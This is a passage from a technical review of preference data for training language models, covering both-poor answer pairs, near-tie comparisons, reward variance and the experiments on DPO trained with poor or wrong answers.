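Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. A policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt, so its choice depends on how much better one answer is than another, not on how good any of them is in absolute terms.

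Both-poor pairs can still be a problem because the best policy depends on the relative scores of all the answers, including good ones that the annotators never saw. Suppose the starting model writes a program like the text-deleting one 50% of the time, a program like the crashing one 40% of the time and a working program 10% of the time. Annotators have compared only the two kinds of failure, and their choices put the text-deleting program one point above the crashing one. With $\beta$ set to 1 for simplicity, if the reward model scores a working program three points above the text-deleting one, the best policy produces working programs 76% of the time. If it scores a working program one point below the text-deleting one, the best policy produces working programs only 5% of the time. Both sets of scores fit the annotators' labels equally well.

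According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), a theoretical study of human comparisons, exact preference probabilities fix the scores up to a single constant only if the comparisons connect all the answers, directly or through a chain. If a prompt yields only both-poor pairs, no comparison connects the failures to the successes, and the reward model has to extrapolate from what it learned on other prompts.

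Reward models generalize imperfectly, and their accuracy on answers like those they were trained on is a weak guide to their accuracy on others. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on answers from a public dataset and another on answers from the policy itself. The first ordered 76.2% of the dataset's pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's. The second ordered 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly and 63.0% of the dataset's. The experiment varied the source of the answers, not their quality, so it doesn't measure how well a reward model trained on poor answers judges good ones.

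The penalty for moving away from the starting model offers only partial protection, because nearly all of that model's answers fail when a prompt is far too hard.

Comparing answers to different prompts could, in principle, determine the constant. An annotator who prefers a correct answer about the sky to a failing merge program links the scores of the two prompts. Sun and colleagues show that, when answers are sampled at random, such comparisons have larger score gaps on average than comparisons within a prompt, which makes them easier to label correctly. But the annotator then has to weigh answers to unrelated questions, and may prefer an answer because its question is more interesting to them.

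### Near-ties in theory and in practice

In statistical theory, the pairs that annotators find hardest appear to be the most informative. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people prefer A with probability $q$, one label carries Fisher information of $q(1-q)$ about the gap between the two scores. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.20 when they differ by one and 0.045 when they differ by three. One label on an even pair therefore gives more information than five labels on a pair with a gap of three, where the better answer already wins about 95% of the time and seeing it win again adds little.

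Practitioners nevertheless discard near-ties. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model "after filtering out samples with similar responses" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a paper on open reward models, gives overly subtle differences and inconsistent labels as reasons to filter public preference data. Nvidia also dropped pairs on which its annotators' preferences averaged to zero.

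Part of the explanation is that equal scores and similar answers are different things. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, or features, $\phi$, and computes the score from them. In Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, the information that a set of labels gives about this last step is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i (\phi_{i,1} - \phi_{i,2})(\phi_{i,1} - \phi_{i,2})^\top\, q_i(1-q_i)$$

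If two answers are nearly identical, the difference between their features is close to zero, so a label on them gives almost no information, even if both are equally likely to be preferred. The two failing programs are also equally likely to be preferred, but they are very different, so a label on them is valuable by this formula.

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which pairs to label, on two datasets and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% was less effective and less stable than a method that also selected for varied features. They recommend choosing pairs with moderate score differences. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so tired or careless annotators cannot explain the result.

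The rest of the explanation lies with the annotators. Carelessness at a constant rate does not justify discarding near-ties, because it reduces the information from clear pairs proportionally more. In the coin-flip model of Liu and colleagues, if annotators take care on 80% of pairs, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.16 at a gap of zero and from 0.045 to 0.011 at a gap of three. Discarding near-ties is justified only if something else affects the labels when the answers are close.

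Xing describes what that might be. In the notation used here, the probability that the annotator prefers the first answer is

$$q = \sigma(b + a\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a careful reader would find, $a$ is how much attention the annotator gives to that difference, and $b$ is a tendency unrelated to it, such as a liking for longer answers or for whichever comes first. If $a$ and $b$ are known, the information about $\Delta$ is $a^2 q(1-q)$. Cutting attention to a fifth therefore cuts the maximum information to a twenty-fifth. To tell whether an answer is one point better or one point worse, with at most a 5% chance of error, a project needs at least 4 labels at full attention ($a = 1$) and at least 81 at $a = 0.2$.

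An even split can therefore mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better and the annotators missed the reason. Xing calls such comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". If the text-deleting program loses data only in a rare case that nobody tested, annotators may split evenly between it and a correct program, and the Bradley-Terry model will score the two as equals. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) describe a related problem in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. If the noise in people's judgments varies between prompts, doubling both the noise and the quality gap leaves every preference probability unchanged, so labels alone cannot distinguish a prompt with similar answers from one that people find confusing.

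Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In an example adapted from Xing, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. B is obviously better than C, but A's advantages over both are subtle. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these votes ranks B above A, because B's large win over C counts for more than A's two narrow wins.

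Real votes show some sign of this. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. About 4.2% of the variation in the models' winning margins could not fit any single set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging well takes the most effort. Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern, so this is at best indirect evidence about attention.

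The tendency $b$ matters most when the quality gap is small. If $b = 0.3$ in favor of the longer answer, the longer of two equally good answers wins 57% of the time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) first found that annotators tended to prefer higher-quality outputs, which were usually also longer. The researchers then rewrote the weaker outputs to reverse the length difference and had annotators judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the annotators' original advantage over guessing, but caution that this need not be a bias, since better answers may need to be longer.

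Some projects build such a tendency into their rules. Nvidia, for example, favored the shorter of two tied answers. In the human audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers were otherwise tied. These rules are sensible for a person who has to choose, but the resulting label reflects style, and the training data doesn't show that correctness played no part in it.

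Near-ties are therefore informative only if annotators respond to quality when the difference is small, which they often don't. This is a reason to avoid forcing them to pick a winner, but not necessarily to discard the pairs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, argues that ties are not noise, because people can value two options equally, and cites work in which modelling ties improved preference learning. A project can keep this information by recording ties. It can also give a sample of evenly split pairs to annotators who have more time or tools for running the code. If the split then moves away from 50%, the first annotators missed a difference.

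### Reward variance and the speed of training

The success rate also affects the stage after annotation, when a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on scores. Suppose the score is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a poor one. The variance of the score across the model's answers is then $p(1-p)$, exactly half the chance of a mixed pair. The direction in which training moves the policy, the gradient, depends on the same quantity:

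$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\big(g_{\text{acceptable}} - g_{\text{poor}}\big)$$

$g_{\text{acceptable}}$ is the average change to the model's parameters that would make an acceptable answer more likely, and $g_{\text{poor}}$ is the same for a poor answer. If the model always fails or always succeeds, the gradient is zero.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for graded scores, such as those from a reward model. For each prompt, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the answers' scores, raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the answers and on how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The bound does not depend on the average score, so the gradient is zero when all answers score the same, whether they are all bad or all good.

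They tested this on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, both small and old by today's standards. Three of the datasets contained many prompts for which the model's answers had low average scores with almost no variation. Reinforcement learning barely improved the model on those prompts, but SFT did improve it, because imitating a good example still produces a gradient when all the model's own answers are bad. On some datasets, after a short SFT phase on 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the score it reached after SFT on all of them.

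In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues extend the result from single steps to whole training runs. The time needed to raise the average score by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. They also give an equivalent definition that links variance directly to comparisons:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

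with $y$ and $y'$ sampled independently from the policy. Variance is therefore half the average squared gap between two answers, and a prompt with low variance is one on which most pairs are near-ties in the reward model's scores.

A reward model can be accurate and still give answers scores that vary little. The researchers took a high-quality reward model as the true standard and built a version that ranked all answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. Although perfectly accurate, this version improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate models whose scores were further apart. Across the reward models they tried, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one pass through the data. Accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28, but that figure includes the perfectly accurate model built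 to have low variance.

High variance speeds up movement in whatever direction the scores favor, even if the answers don't improve. In another of their experiments, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but true quality did not rise with them because the model was inaccurate. This is a particular danger on hard prompts. If a reward model separates failing programs by length or tone, their scores can vary widely even though none of them works, and the policy will quickly learn to produce the length or tone that the model rewards.

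### Preference variance in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but a similar argument applies. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, define the preference variance of a prompt as

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two independent answers from the policy. Swapping the answers turns a preference of 0.9 into one of 0.1, so the average is always 0.5, and the variance measures how far preferences typically are from a coin flip. It is 0 if all answers are equally preferred and at most 0.25. Their theorem limits the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt:

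$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \rVert \le C \cdot \mathrm{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

The factor $C$ again depends on answer length and on the model's sensitivity to its parameters, and also on $\beta$. The proof splits the pairs into those whose preference is within a distance $c$ of 0.5 and the rest. For pairs close to 0.5, the pushes on the two answers nearly cancel, which leaves a contribution proportional to $c$. The other pairs make up at most a share $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of all pairs. Choosing $c$ to minimize the sum of the two groups' contributions gives the cube root.

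The theorem uses the preferences implied by the policy itself, and both answers are sampled from the policy with no label marking one as "chosen", so it does not cover DPO training on labelled pairs. When DPO starts, the policy is identical to its frozen copy, so every implied preference is exactly 0.5 and the preference variance is zero. If the theorem applied to labelled pairs, DPO could not learn from them at the first step, but it does.

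The idea survives if annotators' preferences replace the policy's. Let $h$ be the probability that annotators prefer $y_1$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the parameter changes that would make each answer more likely. At the first step DPO gives every pair the same weight, and the average gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2h-1)(s_1 - s_2)\big]$$

If people are evenly split on every pair, $2h-1$ is zero and the average gradient vanishes. But each label still moves the model by the full amount, in a direction decided by chance. These moves cancel only over many labels, and Khorasani and colleagues point out that preference datasets often have just one comparison per prompt. Near-ties therefore add noise to training as well as wasting money.

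In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate preference variance from five answers per prompt, scored by a fixed reward model. Their second theorem, meant to justify this by adding terms for the errors involved, offers little assurance. If the policy's implied score for even one possible answer differs from the reward model's by 0.125, the added term is already as large as the highest possible preference variance.

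The experiments are more persuasive, though the effects are small. The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, separately on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, a random half and the lowest half. Across two datasets and three benchmark scores, the highest half came first or tied for first in all 12 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, its length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark was 36.2% with the highest half, 34.9% with the random half and 34.8% with the lowest. The standard error is 1 to 2 points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, and the consistency across comparisons is better evidence. The reward model that selected the prompts also chose the better and worse answers for training, so these runs do not test whether the method works with human labels.

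Another experiment used the preference labels supplied with UltraFeedback. Guo and colleagues call them human annotations, although GPT-4 produced the dataset's original ratings. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for training on all of them. The difference is well within the error, so it doesn't show that the smaller set is better, but it does suggest that the other 90% of the pairs added little, which matters to anyone paying for labels.

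Like the pairwise comparisons behind it, preference variance doesn't show whether the answers to a hard prompt are any good. It depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't change if every answer gets worse by the same amount. If answers were either acceptable or poor, and those within each group were equally preferred, preference variance would be $p(1-p)/2$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable. This is never more than 0.125, though the estimate from a sample of five answers could reach 0.15. Guo and colleagues found prompts with values up to 0.25, so the reward model must also have given very different scores to answers within the acceptable group, the poor group or both. A prompt whose five sampled programs all fail would therefore rank near the top if their scores were clearly different. A team that selects prompts this way still has to check whether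 any of the answers works.

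## What models learn when both answers in a pair are poor

When every sampled answer to a prompt fails, developers have to decide whether to train on the comparisons anyway. Researchers have tested whether such training helps, and their results appear to conflict. In some experiments, training on pairs of poorer answers gave much worse results than training on pairs of good ones. In others, it improved models that could already write better answers than either one in the pair. Nearly all of these experiments used DPO or a close variant, and most relied on AI models for the labels, the final evaluation or both.

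### Better and worse answers at the same gap

One way to isolate quality is to keep the gap between the two answers fixed and change how good both of them are. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *AIR* with Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. For each prompt, they collected four answers from this model and four from other open models, and Llama 3.1 70B scored each answer from 0 to 9. They then built three sets of pairs with the same distribution of score gaps. The chosen answer scored 8 or more in the high set, 7 in the middle set and 6 or less in the low set.

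After DPO on 30,000 pairs, the model trained on the high set beat the one trained on the low set by an average of 9.35 points over six benchmarks. The difference was 17.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and 9.22 points on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 more general prompts. Both benchmarks use a version of GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with GPT-4's own. High-scoring pairs also gave better results when a different AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the answers. He and colleagues suggest that low-scoring pairs may amplify noise from poor answers.

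But the low set was not a set of pairs in which both answers were poor. The trained model's own answers averaged 6.69, and most of the other models averaged between 6 and 7. A scoring guide from another part of the study defines 4 or 5 as "adequate" and 6 or 7 as "strong", so many chosen answers in the low set were probably usable. The 9.35 points also don't show whether the low-scoring pairs harmed the model or just helped it less.

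Leaving out low-scoring pairs helps less. Adding a preference for high scores to a process that already selected pairs with a moderate gap raised the average over five benchmarks from 42.60 to 43.96. This gain is probably closer to what a project would get from filtering an ordinary mix of pairs, which already contains many high-scoring ones.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also kept the gap in quality between the two answers constant and got better results when both answers were better. When they varied the two answers separately, better chosen answers consistently improved the model, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. If that holds generally, a both-poor pair is a problem almost entirely because the chosen answer is poor.

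In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored the four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by their similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o. They set aside the third of prompts with the most varied scores and split the rest evenly into a group with high average scores and a group with low ones. They trained two models on each group, with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen copy of the model. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval.

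| Model, method and labels | Before | Low-average third | High-average third | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO, GPT-4 labels | 3.95% | 11.55% | 17.73% | 18.19% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO, GPT-4 labels | 3.95% | 5.17% | 25.24% | 17.54% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO, GPT-4 labels | 4.30% | 7.20% | 6.65% | 6.81% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO, GPT-4 labels | 4.30% | 5.20% | 5.79% | 5.32% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO, human labels | 3.95% | 4.81% | 4.98% | 4.74% |
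| Llama 3 8B, SimPO, human labels | 3.95% | 4.75% | 4.83% | 4.66% |

Training on the low-average pairs improved the model in every row of the table. For Llama 3 8B with GPT-4 labels, the high-average pairs helped far more, averaging 16.8% over three repeats, compared with 11.9% for the low-average pairs. (The text describes the repeats as SimPO runs, but their figures match the DPO row.) For Mistral 7B with DPO, the low-average pairs did slightly better than the high-average pairs on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, another test with an AI judge, and slightly worse on a third test.

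The last two rows use a different dataset, Preference-Dissection, in which people compared two answers per prompt. The difference almost disappeared there, but training on the whole dataset also barely changed the model, so these runs were unlikely to show a difference.

A low average here means that the answers in a pair are unlike GPT-4o's, and AI judges may favor answers that resemble GPT-4o's. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the high-average pairs also gave better results when a reward model supplied the scores, by 27.6% to 4.4% for Llama 3 8B with SimPO. Still, the low-average pairs are just the lowest-scoring third of an ordinary dataset, and nobody checked how many of them contained no acceptable answer.

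### Pairs with identical scores

A third comparison found almost no effect of quality. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on each of two sets from UltraFeedback, one of 2,000 high-quality pairs and one of 2,000 low-quality pairs. GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. Llama's length-adjusted win rate was 2.68% with the high-quality pairs and 2.88% with the low-quality ones. Mistral's was 4.20% with the high-quality pairs and 3.27% with the low-quality ones. The raw win rates were also slightly higher with the low-quality pairs for Llama and with the high-quality pairs for Mistral. Standard errors for similar runs on this benchmark range from about 0.4 to 1.3 points, so these differences could easily be chance.

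This is weak evidence that quality doesn't matter, because the chosen and rejected answers in every pair had identical scores. Pang and colleagues matched the scores to isolate absolute quality, but this also removed most of what DPO learns from, since the choice of which answer to call "chosen" was close to arbitrary. Training on either set slightly lowered Llama's length-adjusted win rate from 3.73% and slightly raised Mistral's from 2.39%. DPO on the full dataset raised them to 9.37% and 5.14%.

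The experiment therefore applies to forced choices between equally good or equally bad answers, where quality made little difference, but it can't show whether a genuine preference between two poor answers is useful. In another test, the same researchers trained models on sets of 5,000 pairs with large, medium and small score gaps, and the results got steadily worse as the gap shrank.

### Training on wrong answers only

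In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of what a model learns from pairs in which both answers are poor. They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, discarded the correct ones, and had GPT-4o judge which of two wrong answers was less wrong. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 such pairs.

They used four tasks in which some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. They scored answers to a knowledge puzzle with three blanks by the share of blanks filled correctly, and answers to a problem about the shortest path through a network by how much longer the proposed path was than the best one. They scored short biographies by the share of facts that retrieved passages supported. For multiple-choice questions about common sense, a separate model rated how plausible each option was.

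The table shows how often the model was right before and after training, using answers from all three models. For the middle column, the researchers kept only the tenth of pairs whose answers GPT-4o scored furthest apart.

| Task | Before | Trained on wrong answers only | Trained on correct over wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge puzzle | 55.5% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
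| Common sense | 66.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Biography | 2.7% | 12.9% | – |

The model learned to give more correct answers from training pairs that contained none. On the shortest-path task, its accuracy more than doubled. Over the three tasks where the researchers tried both kinds of pairs, correct-over-wrong pairs still raised accuracy more, by about 13 points compared with 6 for wrong-only pairs. Wrong-only pairs did better on the shortest-path task, but that could be chance, since each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions. Their gain over the starting model is more convincing, because all eight wrong-only runs improved accuracy on that task.

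When GPT-4o directly compared two wrong answers, it picked the less wrong one only 56.2% of the time. Scoring the answers and keeping only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps raised this to 70.9%. Yao and colleagues also trained on labels derived from the true answers. On the shortest-path task, this gave an accuracy of only 22.6%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4o's labels, probably because the labels from the true answers covered pairs with small gaps as well as large ones. When the researchers kept the half of GPT-4o's pairs with the largest gaps instead of the top tenth, accuracy was 22.1%.

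Every set of labels in these runs was meant to rank the answers correctly, so some of the improvement might come from practice with the task or its format rather than from the preferences. A run with the preferences reversed would help to separate these two causes.

These tasks also suit wrong-only training better than many prompts do. A puzzle answer with two correct blanks contains most of the right answer, and a path slightly longer than the shortest one usually shares steps with it. Learning to prefer the less wrong answer therefore moves the model towards the correct one. With the two failing merge programs, this would happen only if annotators preferred the one with the sounder design.

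### Learning from weaker models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn from pairs in which even the chosen answer is no better than what the model could write itself. They hypothesized that the difference between the two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough.

In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback all answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

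A second experiment used the number of bold section headings in an answer as an artificial measure of quality. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average before the researchers trained it on answers with two or three.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The model moved in the preferred direction far past both examples, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. The reversed and equal pairs show that DPO alone didn't cause the rise in headings. The result is encouraging for pairs in which both answers are poor, but it is also a warning, because the pairs showed the model which direction to move in but not where to stop.

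The third experiment is closer to ordinary training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to 50,000 prompts over answers from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This raised the benchmark average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but no chosen answer was better than the model's existing output.

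The largest test started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the same model that He and colleagues used. Each pair contained answers from two small Qwen models, and the larger model's answer was always the chosen one, so no person or AI judge needed to label them. Training on pairs from the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter models raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Even pairs from the two smallest models, with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, raised the average to 59.3.

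The "weak" answers were still acceptable, however. GPT-4o gave the 3-billion-parameter model's answers an average score of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the original data. The 3-billion-parameter model was also better at some tasks than Tülu, the model being trained. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and Tülu scored 31.2.

The two smallest Qwen models solved 66.2% and 39.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and Tülu solved 76.0%. After training on the Qwen models' answers, Tülu solved 79.8%, even though it was already better than both of them. But if the training prompts were about as hard as GSM8K and the two models' successes were independent, both answers would be wrong in only about 21% of pairs. Many of the other pairs would contain one correct answer, usually marked "chosen".

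Geng and colleagues also prove that this kind of learning can work in a much simpler model, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. A list of numbers, or vector, describes each classifier. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves the student's vector in the direction of the first teacher's minus the second's, so any error that the teachers share cancels out. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher point in the ideal direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The student can improve if

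$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$$

The left side is the gap between the teachers multiplied by the student's room for improvement. On the right, $e_0$ is the student's error and $e_\Delta$ is the part of the difference between the teachers that is unrelated to the right answer. Their product is large when the better teacher's labels reinforce mistakes the student already makes. It is usually close to zero if the vectors have many dimensions and the teachers' errors are random. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% help a student with an accuracy of 80%.

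Assuming that errors are random is reasonable for unrelated teachers, but less so for two answers from the model being trained. If the model tends to skip the hard part of a task, and annotators prefer the answers that skip it neatly, the labels reinforce an existing mistake, which is the case the theorem excludes.

### How DPO can make both answers less likely

DPO training can make the chosen answer less likely, because the loss depends only on how far the chosen answer's probability has moved relative to the rejected one's. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowered the loss to 0.63. Halving the probability of the chosen answer and cutting that of the rejected one to an eighth of its original value gives the same loss.

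Pang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and associate it with pairs of very similar answers. It happens because a language model computes every answer's probability from the same parameters. Two failing programs may share most of their lines, so a parameter change that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so any probability the two answers lose goes to other answers. Suppose a model writes a text-deleting program 50% of the time, a crashing one 40%, some other failing program 9% and a working one 1%. Training cuts the text-deleting program to 25% and the crashing one to 5%, which leaves 70% for everything else. If the other answers gain in proportion to their starting probabilities, working programs rise to 7% and other failures to 63%. The training loss doesn't determine this split, so the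 70% could also go entirely to new kinds of failure.

Pan and colleagues work out where DPO would end up if training minimized the loss exactly. Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_r$ that of rejected ones, and assume that the two answers in a pair are independent of each other. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

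The policy shifts towards answers that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the frozen copy, the result is $\pi_c$, so the model imitates the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the exponent is 10. An answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected then gains a factor of 1,024 over one that is equally common in both. Real training stops well before this point, but the formula helps explain how a preference for three headings over two could lead to 81 headings.

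For a working program that appears in neither group, the fraction is zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined. Pan and colleagues make the related point that DPO gets no direct signal to raise the probability of a good answer missing from the pairs. Training can still raise that probability because answers share parameters, as apparently happened in the experiments on wrong answers. Whether it does depends on what the preferred failing answers have in common with a working one.

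Geng and colleagues ran 21 experiments training Tülu on answers from pairs of Qwen models, and only two made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model nearly as good, with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The probabilities of both answers fell during training. The researchers suspect that this did harm because both answers were much better than Tülu's own, so Tülu was learning to avoid good behavior. By the same reasoning, a fall might do less harm, or even some good, when both answers are poor, but these experiments didn't test that.

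The source of the answers can cause a related failure. He and colleagues tried pairs in which every chosen answer came from another model and every rejected one from the model in training. The model averaged 15.88 on three benchmarks, slightly below its 16.87 before training and well below the 29.39 it reached when its own answers appeared on both sides. The researchers blame the steady pressure against the model's own output. The reverse arrangement, with the model's own answers always chosen, averaged 23.37, also below 29.39. They suspect that in both cases the model learned to recognize whose answer it was and ignored quality.

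### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the gap between the two answers' scores. Pairs with identical scores made Llama slightly worse and Mistral slightly better, whatever the answers' quality, while the best results with wrong answers came from the pairs with the largest gaps. In the Qwen experiments, performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. He et al. found that gaps of 2 or 3 points out of 9 beat gaps of 1 by 1.29 points on average and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. Increasing the gap beyond a moderate size therefore brings no further benefit and may do harm.

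The equal score gaps in *AIR* don't guarantee equally reliable labels, though. If AI judges rank poor answers less accurately than good ones, the low set had more wrong labels than the high set. GPT-4o's 56.2% on pairs of wrong answers makes this plausible. Wrong labels could then account for some of the 9.35 points, and better labels might recover them. In the work of Yao and colleagues, however, label accuracy had little relation to the gain in correct answers. In the largest Qwen experiment, the labels only had to be right on average, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them.

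The effect of a chosen answer also depends on how it compares with what the model can already do. In *AIR*, chosen answers in the low set scored below the trained model's average, and those in the high set scored above it. Geng and colleagues found that quality made little difference once the chosen answers were as good as the model's own, but that the gain was smaller when they were much worse. The size of this effect depended on the benchmark. Tülu's average across benchmarks was 4.1 points lower with chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model than with those from the 3-billion-parameter one, but its score on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.3 points lower. *AIR* relied mainly on benchmarks like AlpacaEval 2, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

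When annotators compare a model's own answers to a hard prompt, the chosen answer is about as good as the model can manage, even if it is poor by any outside standard. A pair in *AIR* may score low because it contains the best available answers to a hard prompt, or because it contains two bad attempts at an ordinary one. Only the second kind of pair trains the model to write worse than it can, so the results for the low-scoring set may understate the value of pairs from hard prompts.

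Projects that train a reward model may also be less affected. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) found that text quality in preference pairs influenced models trained with DPO more than those trained with a reward model. This makes sense, because only DPO trains the policy directly on that text. But a reward model trained only on failed answers still has to extrapolate to score a working one. None of the experiments on pairs of poor answers trained a reward model on them, so the size of this problem is unknown.

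Almost none of this evidence involves human annotators.

| Study | Source of the preference labels | Test of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Scores from Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5-72B | AI judges on four benchmarks, automatic checks on two |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4, and people for one dataset | AI judges |
| Pang and colleagues | UltraFeedback's AI scores | GPT-4.1 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o, or measures based on the true answers | Known answers on three tasks, automatic fact-checking on one |
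| Geng and colleagues | Mostly the size of the model that wrote the answer | Mostly automatic checks, with an AI judge for AlpacaEval 2 |

The evidence against training on pairs of poorer answers relies heavily on AI judges, while the evidence for it comes mostly from tasks with known answers. AI judges may reward a polished style that models learn well from high-scoring answers, and tests with known answers don't measure style. People might rank two failing programs more accurately than GPT-4o ranked wrong answers, especially if they can run the code, or they might do worse. The only experiment with human labels used Preference-Dissection, and neither the good pairs nor the poor ones changed the model much.

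## What to do with a pair when both answers are poor

When both answers in a pair are poor, a team can discard the pair, sample more answers, repair one of the two, keep the pair but mark both answers unacceptable, or train with a loss that makes both less likely. Most of these options can be combined. They differ mainly in whether they give the model an example of a good answer and in how much work it takes to get one.

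### Discarding the pair

Discarding a pair keeps its text out of training and needs no further work. The cost is a dataset with fewer hard prompts.

Wang and colleagues used a single-veto rule for HelpSteer3-Preference, which removes a pair if any annotator marks "neither". With the earlier example's 20% chance of a "neither" vote, the rule removes 49% of pairs with three annotators and 67% with five, and hard prompts lose more pairs than easy ones. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 5% chance that any one annotator marks "neither", and half are hard, with a 35% chance. Three annotators then remove 14% of the easy pairs and 73% of the hard ones, so hard prompts fall from half of the dataset to 24%. With five annotators they fall to 13%, so a project that adds annotators to get better labels also makes its dataset easier.

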